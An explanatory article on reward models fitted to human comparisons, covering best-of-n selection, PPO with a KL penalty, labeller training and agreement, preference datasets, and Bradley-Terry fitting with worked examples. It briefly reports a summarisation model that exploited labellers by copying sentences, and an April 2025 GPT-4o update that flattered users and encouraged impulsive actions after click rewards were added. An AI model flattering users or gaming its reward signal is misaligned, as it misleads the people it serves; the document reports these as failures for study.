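# Learning a scoring function from human preferences: best-of-n selection compared with PPO fine-tuning

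## What a learned scoring function is, and two ways to use it

A learned scoring function is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Most papers call it a reward model. To train it, researchers collect thousands of comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model until its scores predict those choices. Its main use is to improve language models on tasks where nobody can write down a test of quality. Language models are programs that write text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

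Developers can use the scoring function in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model produces n answers to a prompt, the function scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. In policy-gradient training, the scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because both methods favour high-scoring answers, errors in the scoring function affect both.

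### Why people compare answers instead of writing a formula

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this example to explain the danger of a rough substitute, which the robot may maximise without doing what the engineer wanted. Demonstrations do not always help either, because a person cannot easily act out a task for a machine with many joints and a very non-human body, but the person can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

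Text has the same problem. Researchers long graded machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that critics had found ROUGE a poor guide to human judgment. They also argued that a model trained to imitate human summaries isn't taught that inventing a fact is worse than picking the wrong synonym, and that it learns from bad summaries as well as good ones. In their experiments, human judges preferred summaries optimised for a learned score to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

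In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking people for absolute scores instead of comparisons. They found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one footnote with no figures, though Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier for people in some domains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue for comparisons over asking people to write model answers, because comparing two answers is often much easier than composing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy.

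### What the function takes in and gives out

The scoring function F(x,y) takes a prompt x and a complete answer y, and returns one real number for the whole answer. In the usual construction, as Liu and colleagues describe it, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The function needs neither a correct answer to check against nor a person present when it runs. This matters because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive to have people assess all of it. With a learned function supplying the rewards, their human judges gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of that experience.

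The score has no unit and no natural zero. It is fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. With a gap of 1, people are predicted to choose the higher-scored answer about 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another. This does no harm in either use, because best-of-n only ranks answers to the same prompt, and in training a constant bonus for every answer to a prompt favours none of them.

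### The policy and the reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole answer y, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

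Both uses of F start from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the language model before any optimisation against the score. Developers usually produce it by supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a model to imitate example answers. They do this because a pretrained model merely continues text. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

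A prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, is enough to show how the arithmetic works, though a real model can give an astronomical number of answers. Fitting F to human comparisons of the three will give scores of about 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Score F(x,y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

Before optimisation, the mean score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The answer people like best is also the rarest, and a system that always gave it would score 2.

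### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Any method that produces C more often moves away from the reference policy. Researchers measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. For a set of prompts, the divergence is the average over the prompts.

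If the reference policy answers a prompt with yes or no, each with probability 0.5, a new policy that answers yes 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers yes has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The order of the two policies matters, and swapping them in the 90 per cent case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. Since the sum weights each answer by its probability under the new policy, the divergence is largest when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave. With the three answers above, always giving A results in a divergence of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51 nats, while always giving C results in ln(1/0.1), about 2.30.

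### Selecting with the score and training against it

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. For each query, the system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each one with F and returns the highest-scoring answer. With n = 4, the draws might be A, A, B and A, and the user gets B. The user can get C only if it is among the draws, so the method can only return answers that the reference policy already produces sometimes. The distribution of returned answers still changes. B and C are more likely than under the reference policy, so the new distribution has a nonzero KL divergence from it.

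Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a scoring function to human judgments and then training a policy against it. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's own answers, and β, the KL weight, sets the price of each nat of movement. PPO works towards this by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights in favour of the better ones, with a limit on how far each update moves the policy.

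Suppose training shifts the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean score rises from 0.5 to 1.3 and the divergence from 0 to 0.585 nats. With β = 1, the objective therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.715. A policy that always answers C has a mean score of 2 but a divergence of 2.303 nats, so its objective is −0.303, lower than the 0.5 before training. Stiennon and colleagues say they penalize divergence to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which they trained the scoring function.

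| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | stay the same | change |
| Computation before use, beyond fitting F | none | a training run |
| Computation for each query | n answers and n scorings | one answer |
| F must run while users wait | yes | no |
| To optimise more or less | pick another n | train again, or go back to a saved copy |

Counting sampled answers gives a rough comparison of the compute each method needs. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled answers. A much smaller experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used about 61,000 per run (60 rounds of 1,024). Best-of-16 draws fifteen more answers per query than ordinary sampling, so it generates two million extra answers after about 133,000 queries, and 61,000 after about 4,100. The true break-even points come later, because PPO also has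 to compute weight updates from its training samples. A service with millions of users would still reach them soon, but a research team that needs a few hundred good answers never will.

### Where the method came from

Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to learning to rank, which used human judgments to order search results. These judgments came from explicit feedback or from records of which results people clicked.

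Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better clip. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices while training a policy to maximise it, using the older policy-gradient algorithms A2C and TRPO. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

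Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, using PPO with a KL penalty. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the training had worked as designed, but the labellers' judgments were a poor measure of summary quality.

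In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their labellers more closely and collecting about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Part of the gain came because the models trained on the comparisons wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points.

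The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built to follow instructions of every kind (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for fitting the scoring function and 31,000 for PPO. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, and not with human values at large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way later that year, with slight changes to the data collection.

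*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a simple classification loss, so it needs neither a separate scoring function nor reinforcement learning.

Developers may not need a learned score when a program can check the answer. They can instead use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by, for example, comparing a final answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. By 2026 such rewards had replaced learned scores in much of the training on mathematics and code. For example, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, took a coding model straight from supervised fine-tuning to verifiable rewards. Learned scores are still used for open-ended tasks such as conversation. For these tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also describes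 a newer option, in which a language model grades each answer against a written rubric. Training with a learned score can also nearly match training with a verifier on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on chat prompts with a learned score, it solved 79.2 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 per cent after training on mathematics with a verifier, although the verifier-trained model kept a small lead on the hardest problems.

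## Collecting the human comparisons

Researchers choose a set of prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and pay people to say which answer is better. They fit a scoring function to those choices and use it to improve the policy, then usually collect new comparisons on answers sampled from the improved policy. Stiennon and colleagues described their procedure in unusual detail, so their 64,832 comparisons of summaries are the main example here.

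### Choosing the prompts

Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts, each summarized by its author. They kept 123,169 posts from forums that a general reader could follow, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would have less influence on people's judgments. They decided against training on a more commonly used set of news articles because copying the first three sentences of an article already makes a strong summary.

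A general assistant needs a wider range of prompts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, fitted the same kind of scoring function to 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets, then tested every function on the same broad set of instructions. The function fitted to UltraFeedback, which also supplied the test prompts, ranked 82.2 per cent of the test pairs correctly. The functions fitted to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which lean towards safety questions, ranked 74.0 and 74.8 per cent correctly. The test labels came from another scoring model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. The drop of about eight points is still a good reason to collect prompts that match the assistant's intended use.

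### Choosing the answers to compare

Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from whatever policies they had at the time and admit that they had no systematic plan. According to their breakdown of the final training set, about 44 per cent of the pairs compared a human-written summary with a model's, and just under a quarter included at least one summary from a PPO-trained policy. The other summaries came from supervised models and best-of-n selection, with n between 8 and 512.

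The mix determines what the function can learn. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed depends on two properties of the data. One is the margin, the gap in score between two answers. If the gap is wide, a function with moderately wrong scores will still rank the pair correctly. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the pairs in the dataset determine the score differences that matter in use. Connectivity is zero if two candidate functions agree on every pair in the dataset but disagree on pairs they will have to rank later. For example, a dataset that only compares A with B contains no information about C.

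A common way to build pairs is to sample N answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the judge never errs and the losing answer is a separate draw from the same policy. The fitted score is then, up to a constant,

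$$F(x,y) = \ln\frac{P_N(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where P_N(y|x) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C is the best of N draws unless every draw misses it, so its probability is 1 − 0.9^N. A is the best only if every draw is A, which has probability 0.6^N, and B takes the remainder. After dropping pairs in which both answers are the same, the data look like this:

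| N | Fitted gap, A to B | Fitted gap, B to C | Pairs of A and B | Pairs of A and C | Pairs of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 8 | 3.90 | 1.42 | 31% | 42% | 26% |
| 32 | 13.67 | 4.44 | 2% | 65% | 33% |

The fitted scores always put the three answers in the right order. Both gaps were 1 in the original scores, but the fitted gaps are very different because they depend on N and on how often the policy gives each answer. A larger N widens every gap, which makes the order easier to learn, but it also means that almost every pair includes C. Unless developers rescale the scores, a given KL weight β restrains later training less when the gaps are larger.

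Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the bottleneck. In their test, a scoring model judged answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, and the second dataset needed half as many generated answers. But they count each finished pair as one label, which understates the work a large N requires when people do the judging. They estimate that finding the best of N answers takes about log₂ N pairwise comparisons, which is actually the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The whole tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, so the N = 16 dataset would need 30,720 human judgments and the N = 2 dataset only 8,192. A large N saves human effort only where people can pick out the best of many at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

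They also recommend using a policy that often produces answers in the range where the function will have to make distinctions, because the margin between two answers grows with the share of sampled answers that fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when they sampled more low-scoring answers and fell substantially when they sampled more high-scoring ones. Sampling more top-scoring answers also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems. There the function had to separate correct solutions from plausible wrong ones, and a policy that is nearly always right produces too few of the wrong ones.

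### Pairs, longer lists and ratings

Reading the prompt takes time, and a labeller who has read it can judge more than two answers, so Ziegler and colleagues showed four at once and asked for the best. From this choice, researchers learn that the winner beats the other three, but not how those three rank. Ranking all four would give six ordered pairs, but labellers would have to do more work to distinguish between mediocre answers.

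Researchers can also ask labellers how sure they are of each choice. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale running from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. They fitted the scoring function only to which summary won, but used the confidence values to select more reliable comparisons for choosing between scoring functions. In a separate evaluation, used for diagnosis, labellers scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. These ratings showed that training had improved coverage most, which simple comparisons could not have shown.

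### Instructing and training the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues' instructions to labellers badly failed to convey what they wanted their summarisation model to learn. The instructions said to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, and the model learned to copy. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news articles. The labellers had some reason for this preference, since copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained only by imitation.

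Stiennon and colleagues responded by doing many comparisons themselves before writing any instructions. They defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, and listed the qualities to look for in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

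In the main task, labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers paid labellers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. All this was expensive, and labelling the training set took thousands of hours.

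### Measuring agreement

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries from one supervised model. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4). Given the margins of error, the two rates are about the same.

Comparing this agreement rate with the earlier project's requires a correction for chance, because random guessing gives 50 per cent agreement on pairs but only 25 per cent on a choice from four. A standard correction subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate and divides the result by one minus the chance rate, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

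| Task | Researchers with each other | Labellers with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment, choice from four | 60% (0.47) | 38% (0.17) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, choice from four | 60% (0.47) | 46% (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries, pairs | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other to about the same degree in both projects, but the labellers' agreement with researchers roughly doubled on Reddit summaries. The comparison is rough because the two projects sampled different summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues left out cases where someone had no preference. Still, closer supervision is the obvious explanation for most of the change.

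Even perfect labellers would sometimes disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer B to A in the running example 73 per cent of the time, so two independent labellers will agree on that pair only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). They will agree on A and C 79 per cent of the time. In the training set of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, which fits a mixture of close and easy pairs. Their agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, which were two samples from the same trained policy, to about 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest pairs.

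Taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues still collected one label for most pairs, preferring to spend the money on labelling more pairs, which also makes the scoring function more accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was better than dropping them. Excluding labellers with lower agreement did not help.

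High agreement with researchers is the right goal only if the researchers judge quality correctly. Stiennon and colleagues thought it acceptable to rely on the researchers' judgement for summaries. For tasks where people differ about how a model should behave, they argued that the groups affected should help define good behaviour and be hired as labellers. Of the 21 labellers who answered their survey, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino.

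### Collecting again from the improved policy

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons during training. Their system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for labellers while PPO ran, and refitted the scoring function 19 times. With 60,000 labels, this method beat a run whose comparisons used only the original model's answers in 64 per cent of judgments on Reddit posts and 65 per cent on news. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, collecting labels during training made no difference.

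With continuous labelling, however, a bug in any part stopped the whole system. The scoring function might also have learned from a careless labeller's answers before the researchers identified that person, and they suspected that this was why they had missed the copying problem. They concluded that it would work better to label a large batch, fit the function, train the policy with the function frozen, and then sample the next batch from the new policy.

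Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and fitted successive scoring functions to all the labels they had so far, about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and then 64,700 comparisons. Labellers' standards might shift over a long project, so in most batches the researchers repeated one test, comparing summaries from the supervised model with human-written ones. The share of comparisons the model won stayed roughly constant.

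### A current dataset: HelpSteer3-Preference

Newer datasets cover more than summaries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons released by Nvidia. About 46 per cent are general requests, 22 per cent concern code, 20 per cent are in languages other than English and 12 per cent concern science and mathematics. The prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and two of 17 language models answered each one. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those judging code needed experience in software engineering, and those judging science needed a relevant degree.

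Three to five labellers judged each pair of answers independently. They first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on scales that included correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a short written reason. They could also declare both answers invalid. Under the rules, helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness and then clarity, and the shorter answer should win only if there is a tie. In one worked example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that has the right date but names England. Labellers could use a search engine but not a language model.

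For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Like the measure in the table above, kappa corrects for chance, but this version weights each disagreement by the square of its size on the scale from −3 to 3, so a disagreement between "slightly better" and "better" hardly counts. They also calculated it after removing outliers and disputed pairs, which they say partly explains the high figure. It is therefore not evidence that these labellers agreed more than those of Stiennon and colleagues, and the filtering will have removed some questions on which people genuinely differ.

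### AI judges and user clicks

Human labels of this quality are slow and expensive to collect, and a language model can judge pairs for much less. UltraFeedback, for example, used GPT-4. Wang and colleagues object that such data reproduce the judge's errors and its known bias toward its own answers. They cite GPT-4's accuracy of 86 per cent on RewardBench, a test of scoring functions, which is well below that of the best functions trained on human labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the same paper they dismiss RewardBench as flawed and nearly saturated, and GPT-4 was already an old model by then. They also say they know of no study comparing language models with human specialists as judges. Finally, they point out that leading AI companies still pay specialists to label data, which suggests that human labels are worth having but doesn't show which tasks need them.

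Feedback from users is cheaper still, but in April 2025 it contributed to a public failure. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already conceded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI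 has not published a comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so their share of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI still considers clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user who clicks has seen only one answer, has no instructions about what to reward, and may well enjoy being told that a bad idea is good. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before release, using measures that included the same clicks, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' feedback.

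## Fitting the scoring function

Each comparison in the dataset has a prompt x, the answer y_w that a person preferred, and the answer y_l that they rejected. Fitting adjusts F until the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected answers match how consistently people chose one over the other. It does this by reducing a loss, a single number derived from the Bradley-Terry model.

### From choices to a loss

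Bradley and Terry's model, published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength. If B has strength 2.72 and A has strength 1, people will prefer B in 2.72/3.72 of comparisons, or 73 per cent. A neural network's output can be negative, so researchers write the strength of an answer as e raised to its score. The probability that a person prefers y to y' is then

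$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{F(x,y)}}{e^{F(x,y)} + e^{F(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(F(x,y) - F(x,y')\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^F(x,y) gives the second form.

If the N labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its N choices. Maximum likelihood selects the F for which this product is largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so the same F minimises

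$$L(F) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(F(x_i, y_{w,i}) - F(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

For one comparison, the loss depends only on the gap d, the winner's score minus the loser's.

| Gap d | Predicted probability of the choice made | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |

The last column shows how strongly each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in a training step. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so the size of the push is the probability that the function gave to the opposite choice. The push from a pair ranked wrongly by one point is about six times as strong as the push from a pair ranked correctly by two.

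A label's pull can never exceed 1, which limits the damage from any single wrong label. But a wrong label keeps pulling for as long as training continues. If the function correctly scores one answer four points above another and the labeller chose the worse one, that label pulls with a force of 0.98.

### Fitting the three answers

Suppose labellers compare each pair of answers in the running example 100 times. B beats A in 73 comparisons, C beats B in 73, and C beats A in 88. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of winning, so the counts give

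- B minus A: ln(73/27) = 0.995
- C minus B: ln(73/27) = 0.995
- C minus A: ln(88/12) = 1.992

The first two gaps add up to 1.990, almost exactly the third, so one set of scores can fit all three counts. With A fixed at 0, maximum likelihood gives B a score of 0.995 and C a score of 1.991. Within rounding, these are the scores of 0, 1 and 2 used since the start of the example.

Gradient descent reaches the same result without computing log-odds. If all three scores start at 0, the function predicts that every answer will win 100 of its 200 comparisons. C won 161, so its score rises. A won 39, so its score falls. B won 100, so its score stays the same. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

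At that point the average loss is 0.511, compared with 0.693 for a function that gives all three answers the same score. No function can have a lower average loss on these counts, because people sometimes chose A over B and no score can predict when.

Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for a pair. Stiennon and colleagues collected only one for most of theirs. With a single label, one answer has won every time, so the observed log-odds are infinite. If each answer's score could be adjusted independently, training could keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores indefinitely. In a neural network, many pairs share the same weights, so a change that widens one gap may narrow or reverse others. A large network can still memorise individual pairs if it is trained on them often enough. Lambert says the most common practice is therefore to go through the data only once.

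### Building the function

The network reads the prompt followed by the answer and computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. In a standard language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last one can reflect the whole answer, so engineers attach the scalar head there. The head multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

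$$F(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network. Liu, Shi and Sun list a vector length of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so its head would have 8,192 weights. They point out that if only the head were trained, fitting would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' vectors. In practice, engineers train the whole network, so the vectors change too.

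Stiennon and colleagues started from their model, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and added a head with random weights. The first scores were therefore arbitrary, but the hidden states came from a model that could already write summaries. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, and read the score from the token that marks the end of the response.

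Scoring an answer takes much less computation than writing one. A language model runs once for every token it generates, whereas a scoring function processes the complete answer in a single run, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

The labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. According to Lambert, mixing these pairs into the dataset at random made the scoring function overfit. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data trains on it eight times.

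Ouyang and colleagues instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch and averaged their losses. Each prompt then contributes to one update, and a prompt with nine answers no longer counts six times as much as a prompt with four. Batching also saves computation, because the network can score each of the nine answers once and reuse the scores in all 36 pairs.

The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Two variants account for the strength of the preference, but neither has become standard. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap. If labellers rated the winner 5 and the loser 2, the margin is 3, and a score gap of 2 has the same loss as a gap of −1 in the table above. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly unequal answers further apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements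 were diminishing. Wang and colleagues instead multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, and cite earlier work in which this did better than both the standard loss and the margin.

### Reading the scores

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the missing zero point as a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt and cancels from every comparison:

$$[F(x,y) + c(x)] - [F(x,y') + c(x)] = F(x,y) - F(x,y')$$

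The scores 0, 1 and 2 therefore fit the running example exactly as well as 7, 8 and 9. The trained network will still return definite numbers, but their general level for each prompt, which no comparison has tested, comes from its starting weights and what it learned on other prompts.

A developer therefore has no good reason to withhold every answer that scores below 1, since this rule would reject A under the first set of scores and accept it under the second. Two policies' average scores are comparable only if both policies answer the same prompts, because the unknown constants then cancel.

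Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. This subtracts the same number from every score, so the differences between prompts remain. To interpret a single score, it is better to subtract the score of a known answer to the same prompt. If B is the known answer, the scores become −1, 0 and 1, and C's score of 1 means people would prefer C to B about 73 per cent of the time.

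Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. If every score doubles, the predicted chance that B beats A rises from 73 to 88 per cent.

Ratings can provide the absolute scale that comparisons lack. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested both kinds of label on HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset in which the same answers have both ratings and comparisons. Functions trained to predict the ratings beat Bradley-Terry functions by a large margin across the base models tested, although earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters found little difference. The test was not quite even because the comparison data excluded pairs that labellers could not tell apart. Ratings also require people to use the scale consistently, which Ziegler's labellers struggled to do.

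### When preferences do not fit one ranking

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer C to B and B to A, they also prefer C to A. It also assumes that the score gap between C and A equals the gap between C and B plus the gap between B and A. If C had beaten A in only 75 of the 100 comparisons, with the other counts unchanged, preferences would still be transitive, but no set of scores would fit the counts exactly. The best fit would predict 67 per cent for both C over B and B over A, where the actual rate is 73 per cent, and 81 per cent for C over A, where the actual rate is 75 per cent.

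Pukdee and colleagues showed that, in such cases, training finds the scores whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from people's actual preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected.

This can be a serious problem when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that for another prompt, people prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, each 73 per cent of the time. If the dataset has equal numbers of each pair, all three answers get the same score. If it has 1,000 comparisons of P and Q, 1,000 of Q and R, but only 100 of R and P, then P gets the highest score and R the lowest. The fitted model predicts that people will prefer P to R 81 per cent of the time, but they actually prefer R 73 per cent of the time.

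Such cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers P > Q > R, a third Q > R > P, and a third R > P > Q, then two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. It is less clear how often this happens with language model outputs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, say that real preferences often cycle, but rely mostly on older work about choice and voting.

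One remedy is a function that reads both answers together and predicts the winner. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each answer separately. However, comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 runs of the function, while a scalar head needs only 16. With 64 answers, the pairwise function needs 2,016 runs.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids most of this computation by giving each answer a vector instead of a single score. It compares two answers by combining their vectors with a formula whose sign flips when the answers swap places. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the sine of the angle between two answers serves as their score difference. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70 per cent of the time. On data with cyclic preferences, the method predicted almost all preferences correctly while a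 Bradley-Terry model failed, although the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

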